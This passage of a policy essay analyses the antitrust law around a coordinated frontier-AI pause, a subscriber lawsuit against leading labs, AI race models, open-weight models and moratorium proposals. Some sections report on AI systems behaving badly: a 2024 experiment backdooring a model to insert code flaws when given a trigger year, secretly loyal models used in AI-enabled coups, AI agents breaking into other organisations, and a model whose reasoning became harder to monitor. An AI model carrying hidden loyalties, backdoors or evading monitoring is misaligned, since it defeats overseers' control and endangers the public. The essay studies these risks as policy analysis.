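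Amodei's proposed law covers only frontier developers, which would spare most start-ups. But a successful start-up would still face the full cost of the audits as it approached the frontier, just when it was becoming a serious competitor. A government could avoid this by paying for the audits itself and charging each developer a share of its revenue.

If companies need an agency's permission to enter a market, the agency may end up protecting the companies already in it. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. A temporary ceiling wouldn't require developers below it to get permission, but a permanent licensing system might.

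### Why competitors can't simply agree to stop

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning without inquiry into their effects or the reasons for them.

An agreement to limit output usually belongs to this group. If the only four bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, they can charge more for each loaf because customers can't buy it elsewhere. Courts have seen so few good reasons for such agreements that they don't examine each one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

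The Supreme Court has made exceptions. In 1984 it applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because teams can't run a league without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers would find it hard to use this exception, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

A court might also refuse to consider safety at all. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers competing on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided, in the Sherman Act, that competition produces better results. Companies that think competition is too dangerous in their industry have to persuade Congress to change the law.

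Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, also cites a 1990 case in which lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court found this illegal per se, although many people thought the lawyers deserved more money.

Felstead sees some room to argue that AI is different, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the companies. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is one of scale, and the companies would take a large risk by relying on a court to accept the argument. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and the federal government can't stop state attorneys general from bringing their own cases.

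Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves to a pause:

| Form of pause | Is there an agreement between competitors? | Antitrust risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | No | Low | Rivals may continue |
| Each company hires the same auditor | Arguably, because one company's failed test stops the others | Medium | Companies can leave when their contracts end |
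| The companies sign a contract with each other | Yes | High | A court may cancel it |
| Congress requires the pause | No | Very low | Congress has to pass a law |

Companies are more likely to pause if they promise to do so, tell each other about failed tests, let inspectors in and face a penalty for cheating. But a lawyer suing them could use each of these as evidence of a conspiracy.

A law passed by Congress solves this problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Legislators can also choose a ceiling instead of a freeze, or limit the fees for small companies, which are terms the leading developers have little reason to include in a private contract.

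Other kinds of cooperation carry less risk. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also discusses joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources, none of which requires a company to hold back a product. Holland & Knight similarly distinguish companies that agree to slow down together from companies that invest in safety research together but set their own timetables. One American law protects joint research by guaranteeing that courts will judge it under the rule of reason, but Holland & Knight consider this protection only partial.

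### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions worth less (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

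The plaintiffs date most of the alleged agreement to 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported him within hours. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs cite the July letter from laboratory employees, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as earlier evidence.

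The plaintiffs don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies determined how safe it was. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, and according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They object only to the companies settling the matter among themselves.

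To win, the plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough on its own to get a case past its first stage. Altman wrote on 12 September that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace the frontier, but the only thing he promised to copy was access for outside evaluators, which doesn't limit what OpenAI can build. OpenAI and Anthropic later announced halts of different lengths at different times, which looks more like separate decisions than a joint plan.

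Other evidence could help the plaintiffs. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. If the companies also discussed when to train or release models, records of those conversations could be much stronger evidence than anything they posted online.

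So far the parties have mostly argued about where SpaceXAI should defend itself. The company tried to leave the case and move its part of the dispute to private arbitration, and the plaintiffs objected on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision has no bearing on whether the companies broke the law.

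### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei foresaw the legal problem in his essay and asked the American government to mediate between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

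In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They don't object to safety talks themselves, and they propose a structure for them until Washington has better leadership.

Current and former antitrust officials from both parties also oppose an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He suspects the companies want regulation to keep out newcomers and an exemption so they can stop competing with each other. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Department of Justice's antitrust division under President Biden, said companies can already work together on genuine safety problems. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, invited any laboratory with a concern to discuss it with the division.

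Lina Khan objects to self-regulation more generally. In *Slippery slop*, she compares it to Meta's efforts to oversee itself from 2018 onwards, which she writes seemed meant to keep the government away. She adds that trials later revealed Meta had hidden evidence of harm to children. She thinks product liability and consumer protection laws already apply to AI companies, and that prosecutors should use them against executives whose systems broke into Hugging Face and other organisations. She also wants Congress to require tests of advanced AI, create independent supervisors and break up the largest AI companies.

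The companies disagree about the exemption. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work on safety. This somewhat supports Hanley and Rao, because a company that expected serious legal trouble would probably want the protection.

But OpenAI and the former officials were mostly talking about safety work in general. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the FTC announced that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq notes that this policy covers information such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it. It doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Kanter's view that companies may share what they know about a dangerous model is therefore compatible with Felstead's view that they may not agree to stop building one.

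The lawsuit also shows that the legal risk is real. Subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay appeared, when the companies had done little more than express support for a slowdown. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead argued that the mere possibility of legal action can deter cautious companies from useful cooperation.

Official guidance could reduce this uncertainty without an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of a small group of antitrust experts. Most rejected a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. A company can already ask the Department of Justice whether it would challenge a proposed plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another thought that even weighing safety against competition would conflict with *Professional Engineers*.

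Guidance can show companies what federal agencies intend to do, but it doesn't stop customers or states from suing. It is therefore enough for shared safety tests but too weak to protect a contract to halt training. The Defense Production Act, an American law from 1950, offers a middle option. It lets competitors carry out plans that the government has approved and supervises, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the government used it to help medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

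Calling the request a ruse therefore goes too far, although the critics have good reason to oppose a broad exemption. The companies would need some legal protection for a joint pause, but letting them decide its terms would give them the power that Cohere and Perplexity fear. In *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report that Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, thinks the risks of AI are real but that the public and governments should lead the response.

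Chinese state media have raised the same objection on China's behalf. *China Daily* compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

### What the companies gain and lose

David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", Townhall reports. It adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had ever made an annual profit. The sale has since valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). If rules against new competitors raised that value by 1%, Anthropic's owners would gain about $15 billion.

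A joint freeze could also save the leading companies money. They spend billions on each new generation of models mainly because their rivals do the same. If everyone stopped, they could keep selling their current models without paying to develop the next ones. This is how an ordinary cartel makes money, so a company might support a freeze even if its leaders didn't believe in the danger.

A company that pauses alone, however, can lose customers to its rivals. Anthropic believes it lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos, and both Anthropic and OpenAI later halted some training without waiting for their rivals to agree. A company interested only in a profitable cartel would have waited, so these decisions are some evidence that the companies' fears are sincere.

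They are limited evidence, because Anthropic's six-week delay is short and a reputation for caution may attract customers and investors. Support for rules that would cost the companies more than their rivals would be more convincing. Amodei's waiting period partly meets this test, because it restrains whoever has the best model. Townhall suggests a harder test, which is support for product liability, under which companies pay for the damage their products do. Amodei's September essay didn't mention it. Anthropic might have to pay far more under such a rule than a start-up with few customers would.

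The American Conservative also questions the independence of the evaluators who would check AI companies. It reports that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These connections justify concern, but METR has publicly criticised Anthropic at least twice in 2026. Accenture is a greater concern because Anthropic pays it directly. Governments could avoid both problems by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a fee on the whole industry.

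Amodei may sincerely believe his warnings about AI and still propose rules that benefit Anthropic, and rules proposed for selfish reasons may make AI safer anyway. His motives matter most where outsiders have to trust him, for example on whether Anthropic has stopped a training run.

### Would a training ban need a surveillance state?

A pause could also concentrate power in governments. Jeremy Howard, one of the three researchers who replied to the extinction statement, made this case in a July 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, arguing that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would probably fail and would concentrate power in the few organisations that still had access to the best models.

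The objection is that enforcing a ban would give a government information it could use to spy on citizens or punish its opponents. A model is software that anyone with enough computers can train, so the government has to know who owns those computers and how they are being used. As training methods improve, developers need fewer chips, and the government has to watch smaller and smaller groups of machines.

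Suppose again that a dangerous capability takes 80,000 chips today and the number needed halves every year. After ten years a developer would need:

$$\frac{80{,}000}{2^{10}} \approx 78 \text{ chips}$$

An ordinary office could hold that many, and after 14 years the number would be about five. Inspectors who began with a few enormous data centres would eventually have to monitor universities, small businesses and perhaps private homes.

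Some supporters of a ban accept strict limits from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt, suggested in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it should be illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A server with eight such chips costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so the rule would cover many university laboratories.

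Supporters of a shorter pause can reply that it needs far less monitoring. A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and frontier training runs are still hard to hide, so inspectors could cover most of the risk by visiting those companies and a limited number of other large sites. International inspectors already visit nuclear plants without monitoring the households that use the electricity. AI inspectors could similarly use network taps to avoid reading most of the data on the computers, though checking for secret training on customers' conversations would still intrude on privacy.

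The number of chips needed might fall more slowly during a pause, because researchers use large amounts of compute to test new methods. This would give more time, but some researchers would keep finding improvements on small machines. A permanent ban might then require governments to also restrict what researchers may publish.

The surveillance objection is therefore weak against a pause of a year or two and much stronger against a permanent ban. Even a short pause lets officials shut down a company's most important project, and they could use that power against a developer that had offended the president. A developer should be able to challenge such an order in court. The law could also expire after two years, so legislators would have to vote again before inspectors could start monitoring smaller sites.

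## Would breaking up the largest companies make AI more dangerous?

One worry about a breakup is that more AI developers would race harder and take less care, whereas critics of a pause fear that it would leave too few developers. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes two former OpenAI safety researchers on the pressure to race. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and said that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". The other researcher, who left a few months later, said that rivals can cut corners to catch up with a responsible laboratory, and that this pushes everyone to go faster.

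### A race in which precautions cost time

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this worry mathematically. In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

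A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The variable μ measures how much skill varies between teams. When μ is small, a team can easily overtake another by dropping its precautions.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so winning is better by se. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

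$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the level falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Nobody wants a disaster, but the teams are in much the same trap as the two developers who each refused to stop alone.

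Teams that know more behave differently:

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster if μ is too small for complete safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the winner's lead over the second team | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |

With a larger μ, some winners can afford complete safety, which lowers the average risk. Putting numbers into the model gives these chances of disaster:

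| Hostility and range of skill | Teams | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams and more hostility between them both raise the risk here. The risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team takes more risks when it learns that it is weak, and a leader does the same when it learns that a rival is close behind.

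Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

### The assumptions behind the result

In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, so a monopoly is perfectly safe by assumption. A real monopolist might still hurry to please investors, or fail to understand its own system. The teams in the model also choose their level of safety only once and can't respond to each other, and even a tiny lead guarantees victory.

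In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a version of the model with two competing states, so that the stronger side was likely but not certain to win. This mostly reversed the finding about information. When small leads decided the race, it was more dangerous for states to know each other's progress than to know only their own. Otherwise it was safer, because states often discovered that they were far apart and competed less.

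*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and watch each other. If the shared risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk the firms may either race or hold back, and at high risk their own interest in surviving rules out permanent racing. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a cheating firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. This is the opposite of the 2013 model, where secrecy helps. The newer model's assumption that firms can change speed at any time fits AI companies better, since they decide how fast to move every month.

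Another questionable assumption is that adding a team leaves the others as strong as before, because splitting a company would divide its chips and researchers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) drop this assumption in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* and divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms. In their model, more firms still make the race more dangerous, because each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed.

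In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how the number of developers might affect the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three developers racing, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. With two, it would last about 28 months and the chance would fall to 53%, while with four or five it would last less than 15 months and the chance would rise to 81%. If a limit on research bound all three developers, the chance would fall from 75% to 6%.

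Gan took the 75% from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project and chose the other inputs to fit it, so these figures aren't forecasts. The comparison is still useful, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the danger far more than removing one competitor does.

### Not every breakup adds a competitor

Ordering OpenAI to split into two developers would add a competitor, but the effect depends on how many there already are. In the simplest version of the 2013 model, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 50% to 67%, while going from eight to nine raises it only from 87.5% to 88.9%. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) counts eight developers whose models offer the best combinations of quality and price, compared with two developers three years earlier. One more would change little if all eight are serious contenders, but would matter more if only three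 are, as in Gan's example.

A split would also leave each new company with less money. UChicago Harris (2026), the university department where two of the three economists work, explains that when a market has few firms, extra resources can make each one safer because it can do more safety work alongside its other research, but that above a certain number of firms, they increase the danger.

Unlike supporters of a breakup, Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge. Similarly, OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. Felstead notes that the charter gives no measurable test for when this promise applies, and that keeping it might break antitrust law.

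Separating cloud companies from developers wouldn't add a competitor, at least at first. If Google had to sell Gemini, the same number of companies would be training frontier models. Gemini's new owner would have to pay for chips without Google's advertising profits, and OpenAI and Anthropic would lose investors that also supply their computing power. This might delay large training runs. But a developer without a rich parent company needs revenue sooner, which could make it less willing to hold back a product. A cloud company with no model of its own might also finance new developers to fill its data centres.

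Forcing companies to sell their stakes in rivals could increase the hostility between them, represented by e in the 2013 model. A company that owns part of a competitor gains something if the competitor wins. If two teams each get a tenth of the value of the other's success, e falls from 1 to 0.9. With μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, this lowers the risk from 50% to 44%. Antitrust authorities dislike such stakes because they weaken competition, but weaker competition may be an advantage in a dangerous race.

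Limits on data collection would slow every developer they covered. In Gan's model, a delay that affects everyone equally leaves each developer's chance of winning unchanged. The pressure to race therefore remains, but safety researchers get more time. The delay would probably be short for frontier models, which don't depend mainly on private records, and foreign developers might not face it.

Data sharing is riskier where it helps followers catch up, because a leader with a large lead can take more precautions without falling behind. In the model from "Racing to the Precipice", when teams know each other's capabilities and consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster, cutting the winner's lead from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%.

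Making it easier for customers to switch can lower the risk, because arriving first is worth less if customers can later leave for a better model. When Gan halved the effect of an early arrival on the chance of winning, the risk with three developers fell from 75% to 49%, slightly lower than with two. Interoperability rules might therefore reduce the pressure to race, provided they don't mainly help followers build stronger models.

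*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps that increased the risk of a setback. Being ahead tended to make people more careful, while they took more risks after their opponent had taken one. The unsafe move endangered only the person who chose it, so the experiment doesn't show how people act when a mistake could hurt everyone.

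### What one dominant developer could do

A world with a single developer has dangers that these models leave out. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a handful of people seize control of a country. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and some refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this obstacle.

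"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the army might then adopt it without knowing about that loyalty. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that plans, hacks and designs weapons better than anyone else's.

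Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, but researchers have demonstrated one part of the danger. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Hiding a flaw in code is much simpler than planning a coup, but the experiment shows a developer could fail to remove a hidden instruction.

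Competition is the best defence against a group with sole access to powerful AI, because rivals with similar models might detect or resist an attempt to seize power. It does less to stop a president who can give orders to three companies' systems as easily as to one company's. Having more developers also means having more insiders who could build a secret loyalty into a model. If five developers replaced one and attempts became five times as common, the country would be safer only if each attempt was less than a fifth as likely to succeed.

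A single government project could be just as dangerous. Officials who wanted to stay ahead of other countries would have reason to run it in secret, and legislators and courts would then find it hard to restrain whoever controlled it.

A dominant developer would also be a single point of failure, as Amazon's cloud division was for several British banks in 2025. Having several suppliers would limit that kind of damage. A catastrophe that any developer could cause for everyone is different. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing one, the total risk would be:

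$$1-(1-0.05)^5 \approx 23\%$$

Having more developers therefore helps with failures that society can recover from, and hurts with failures that it can't.

### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights spreads control over it as widely as possible, and the developer can't take it back.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). In September, Mozilla estimated that the general gap with leading American models was just over four months, according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* in Tom's Hardware.

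Critics worry mainly about misuse. Hedlin notes that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can refuse requests, monitor for criminal use and ban customers. The short gap between closed and open models also limits what a cautious developer can achieve alone. Anthropic withheld Mythos for about four months, but if open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone might soon be able to download one with similar hacking skills.

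Some of the best documented misuse has involved closed models. Criminals used Claude to extort 17 organisations, and users of X made sexual deepfakes with Grok. But these cases don't show that open models are safer. Anthropic could discover the extortion because the criminals were using its service, while nobody monitors a model running on a criminal's own computer.

Supporters of open models emphasise independence and price. A customer who has downloaded a model doesn't have to worry about the developer cutting off access, as Anthropic did to Windsurf. Many companies can offer the same open model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Open models also make it harder for a small group to keep powerful AI to itself, which reduces one of the dangers Davidson and his colleagues describe.

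In Gan's model, the race would end if every developer immediately published all its discoveries about making models more capable. None could get ahead, so each would slow to the pace it would keep under a common rule. Publishing weights falls well short of this, because companies release models late and keep some of their research private. Gan also counts only the danger from misaligned AI, not the danger from criminals who download a model.

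Many of the most capable open models are Chinese, so the dispute is also about national power. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, so that developers elsewhere don't depend on Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving AI companies antitrust protection for working together on security if, in return, they regularly publish capable open models that have passed independent risk tests. The institute cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to prompt into ignoring their safety rules.

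A risk test for an open model has to be right the first time, and it has to include versions with the safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. The institute thinks some models are safe enough to publish and good enough to compete with Chinese ones, but admits that the range of such models may be narrow.

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could enforce a ban on open models. An American ban couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded, and Chinese developers could keep publishing their models. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, therefore treats the popularity of Chinese open models as a sign that safeguards controlled by developers can achieve little. A ban could still keep the most capable American models out of circulation, which would matter as long as Chinese developers remained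 behind.

### What competition has done since 2023

Google's response to ChatGPT is a good example of competition speeding up a release. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 but kept it from most of the public, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. It released Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg reported that some employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it. Google also had a profitable search engine to protect, so caution may not have been the only reason for its earlier delay.

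There is much less evidence on safety spending. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, co-led by Leike, that would study how to control superintelligence. Citing people familiar with the matter, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it. That is consistent with the worry about racing, but it is one case, and developers don't publish comparable yearly figures that would show whether safety spending has kept up with capabilities spending.

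Other decisions fit the worry less well. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law may explain that limit. Anthropic also withheld Mythos while its rivals were catching up. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that such delays may not help unless a company also delays development and internal use. The post adds that the American government used export controls to delay another model, Claude Fable, so competition doesn't explain every release date.

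Competition can also reward safety. The Civitas Institute argues that a competitive market can produce well-behaved AI if customers understand the risks. Tom's Hardware reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had a 3.4% rate of misaligned outcomes on one of the company's internal tests, down from 18.8% for an earlier model. But OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor. Customers may never notice that change, although they soon notice when an agent ignores instructions.

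Customers also have little reason to pay for protecting other people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms fall on outsiders, such as victims of sexual deepfakes, so companies have too little incentive to prevent them. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

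None of this shows how a less competitive industry would have behaved. The number of strong developers has grown since 2023, but models have also become more capable and governments have paid more attention to them, so the effect of competition is hard to isolate. A monopolist might have tested its models for longer, but it might also have revealed less about their failures. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records.

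## Can the two responses be combined?

People who want governments to break up the large AI companies instead of pausing AI development may have different reasons for not supporting both. Some think each measure would undermine the other. Others think campaigners and legislators have time for only one, or that one problem matters much more than the other.

### What "instead" means

Most of the measures are compatible. Congress could limit the size of training runs and also order Google to sell Gemini, and Google could obey both laws. Only particular versions of the proposals conflict. A private agreement to stop training would probably break antitrust law, but a pause ordered by Congress wouldn't. A publicly owned computing centre would weaken a pause if it trained frontier models, so the limit on training runs would have to apply to it too.

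A pause could answer the objection that splitting a developer in two adds a competitor to the race, since the extra competitor matters much less if a binding limit stops both halves from racing. The argument that a pause would entrench the leading companies does depend on the two measures being in conflict. It is a good argument against a freeze that the leaders design for themselves, but a weaker one against a ceiling that lets smaller companies catch up.

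The distraction argument holds only if the two causes compete for time and effort. They probably do in Congress, because both would need new laws. But antitrust suits under existing law don't need a vote. The Department of Justice sued Google over search in 2020 and has continued the case during more than three years of warnings about extinction from AI.

Loi and colleagues think the real conflict is over priorities. In their view, longtermism is "designed to override" concern for present harms, and Tegmark's ranking of extinction above every other issue fits this description. But a ranking only matters when two aims conflict. Someone who considers extinction a thousand times worse than monopoly can still support a privacy law that doesn't set back the pause campaign.

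Loi and colleagues also give people who fear extinction a reason to care about present harms. Human rights violations can erode democracies, which may then be unable to cooperate against a common danger. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, but offer no evidence for the comparison.

### The civil society moratorium

On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House, civil society groups published a call for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre says more than 60 organisations and experts back the call. They include Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, and other members of IFEX, an international network that defends free expression. *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (Media Rights Agenda, 2026) reprints the text.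 Other signatories work on labour rights, racial justice, education and the environment.

The signatories give both sets of reasons. They cite experts' warnings that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and they say AI is already enabling mass fraud, speeding up surveillance and weapons systems, eliminating entry-level jobs and "concentrating power and wealth". They don't trust voluntary promises, because companies have gone back to accelerated development after each warning.

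They want governments to ban the development, financing and sale of frontier models and to negotiate a binding treaty. Investors should stop funding the developers and press them to comply. The moratorium would last until five conditions hold:

- Independent assessors certify models against international safety and human rights standards, and confirm that people can contain them and shut them down.
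- Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies have to prevent human rights and environmental harm throughout their supply chains, and their executives can face criminal charges.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as self-improvement that outruns containment.
- Strict controls apply in critical sectors, including health and finance.

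The call defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm". It sets no threshold for capability or compute and would stop companies from deploying or selling such models, so it would probably take some existing models off the market, unlike the 2023 open letter.

A ban on sales would stop the leading developers from profiting from a freeze, but it wouldn't hurt all of them equally. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose most of their revenue, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon would still have search, office software and cloud services. None of the five conditions would break up a company. The moratorium could therefore leave the largest technology companies further ahead of newer rivals, even though its supporters justify it partly by citing concentrated power.

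Civil society groups had different priorities at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Signatories of a statement that AI Now joined asked governments to deal with well-established harms, such as software that influences workers' pay or decides who receives social benefits, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. The two lists of signatories differ, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

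### Other attempts at common ground

The Future of Life Institute helped coordinate a broader statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026. PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence, signed it. So did the consumer group Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project and several trade unions. Individual supporters range from the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon to Yoshua Bengio and Signal's Meredith Whittaker, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.

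The declaration has 34 principles. Those on human control, which Stop the Race to Replace's *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces, repeat the institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. They would also require off-switches and forbid systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) summarises the principles on avoiding concentration of power as calls for shared prosperity and democratic decisions about major social changes. Those calls are vague enough for people who disagree about breakups to sign. The demand for criminal penalties is more specific, and would apply to executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

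The declaration is evidence against Loi and colleagues' claim that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist methods dominate. Whittaker was a prominent critic during the 2023 extinction debate, yet she and Bengio could support the same principles without agreeing on how to value future generations.

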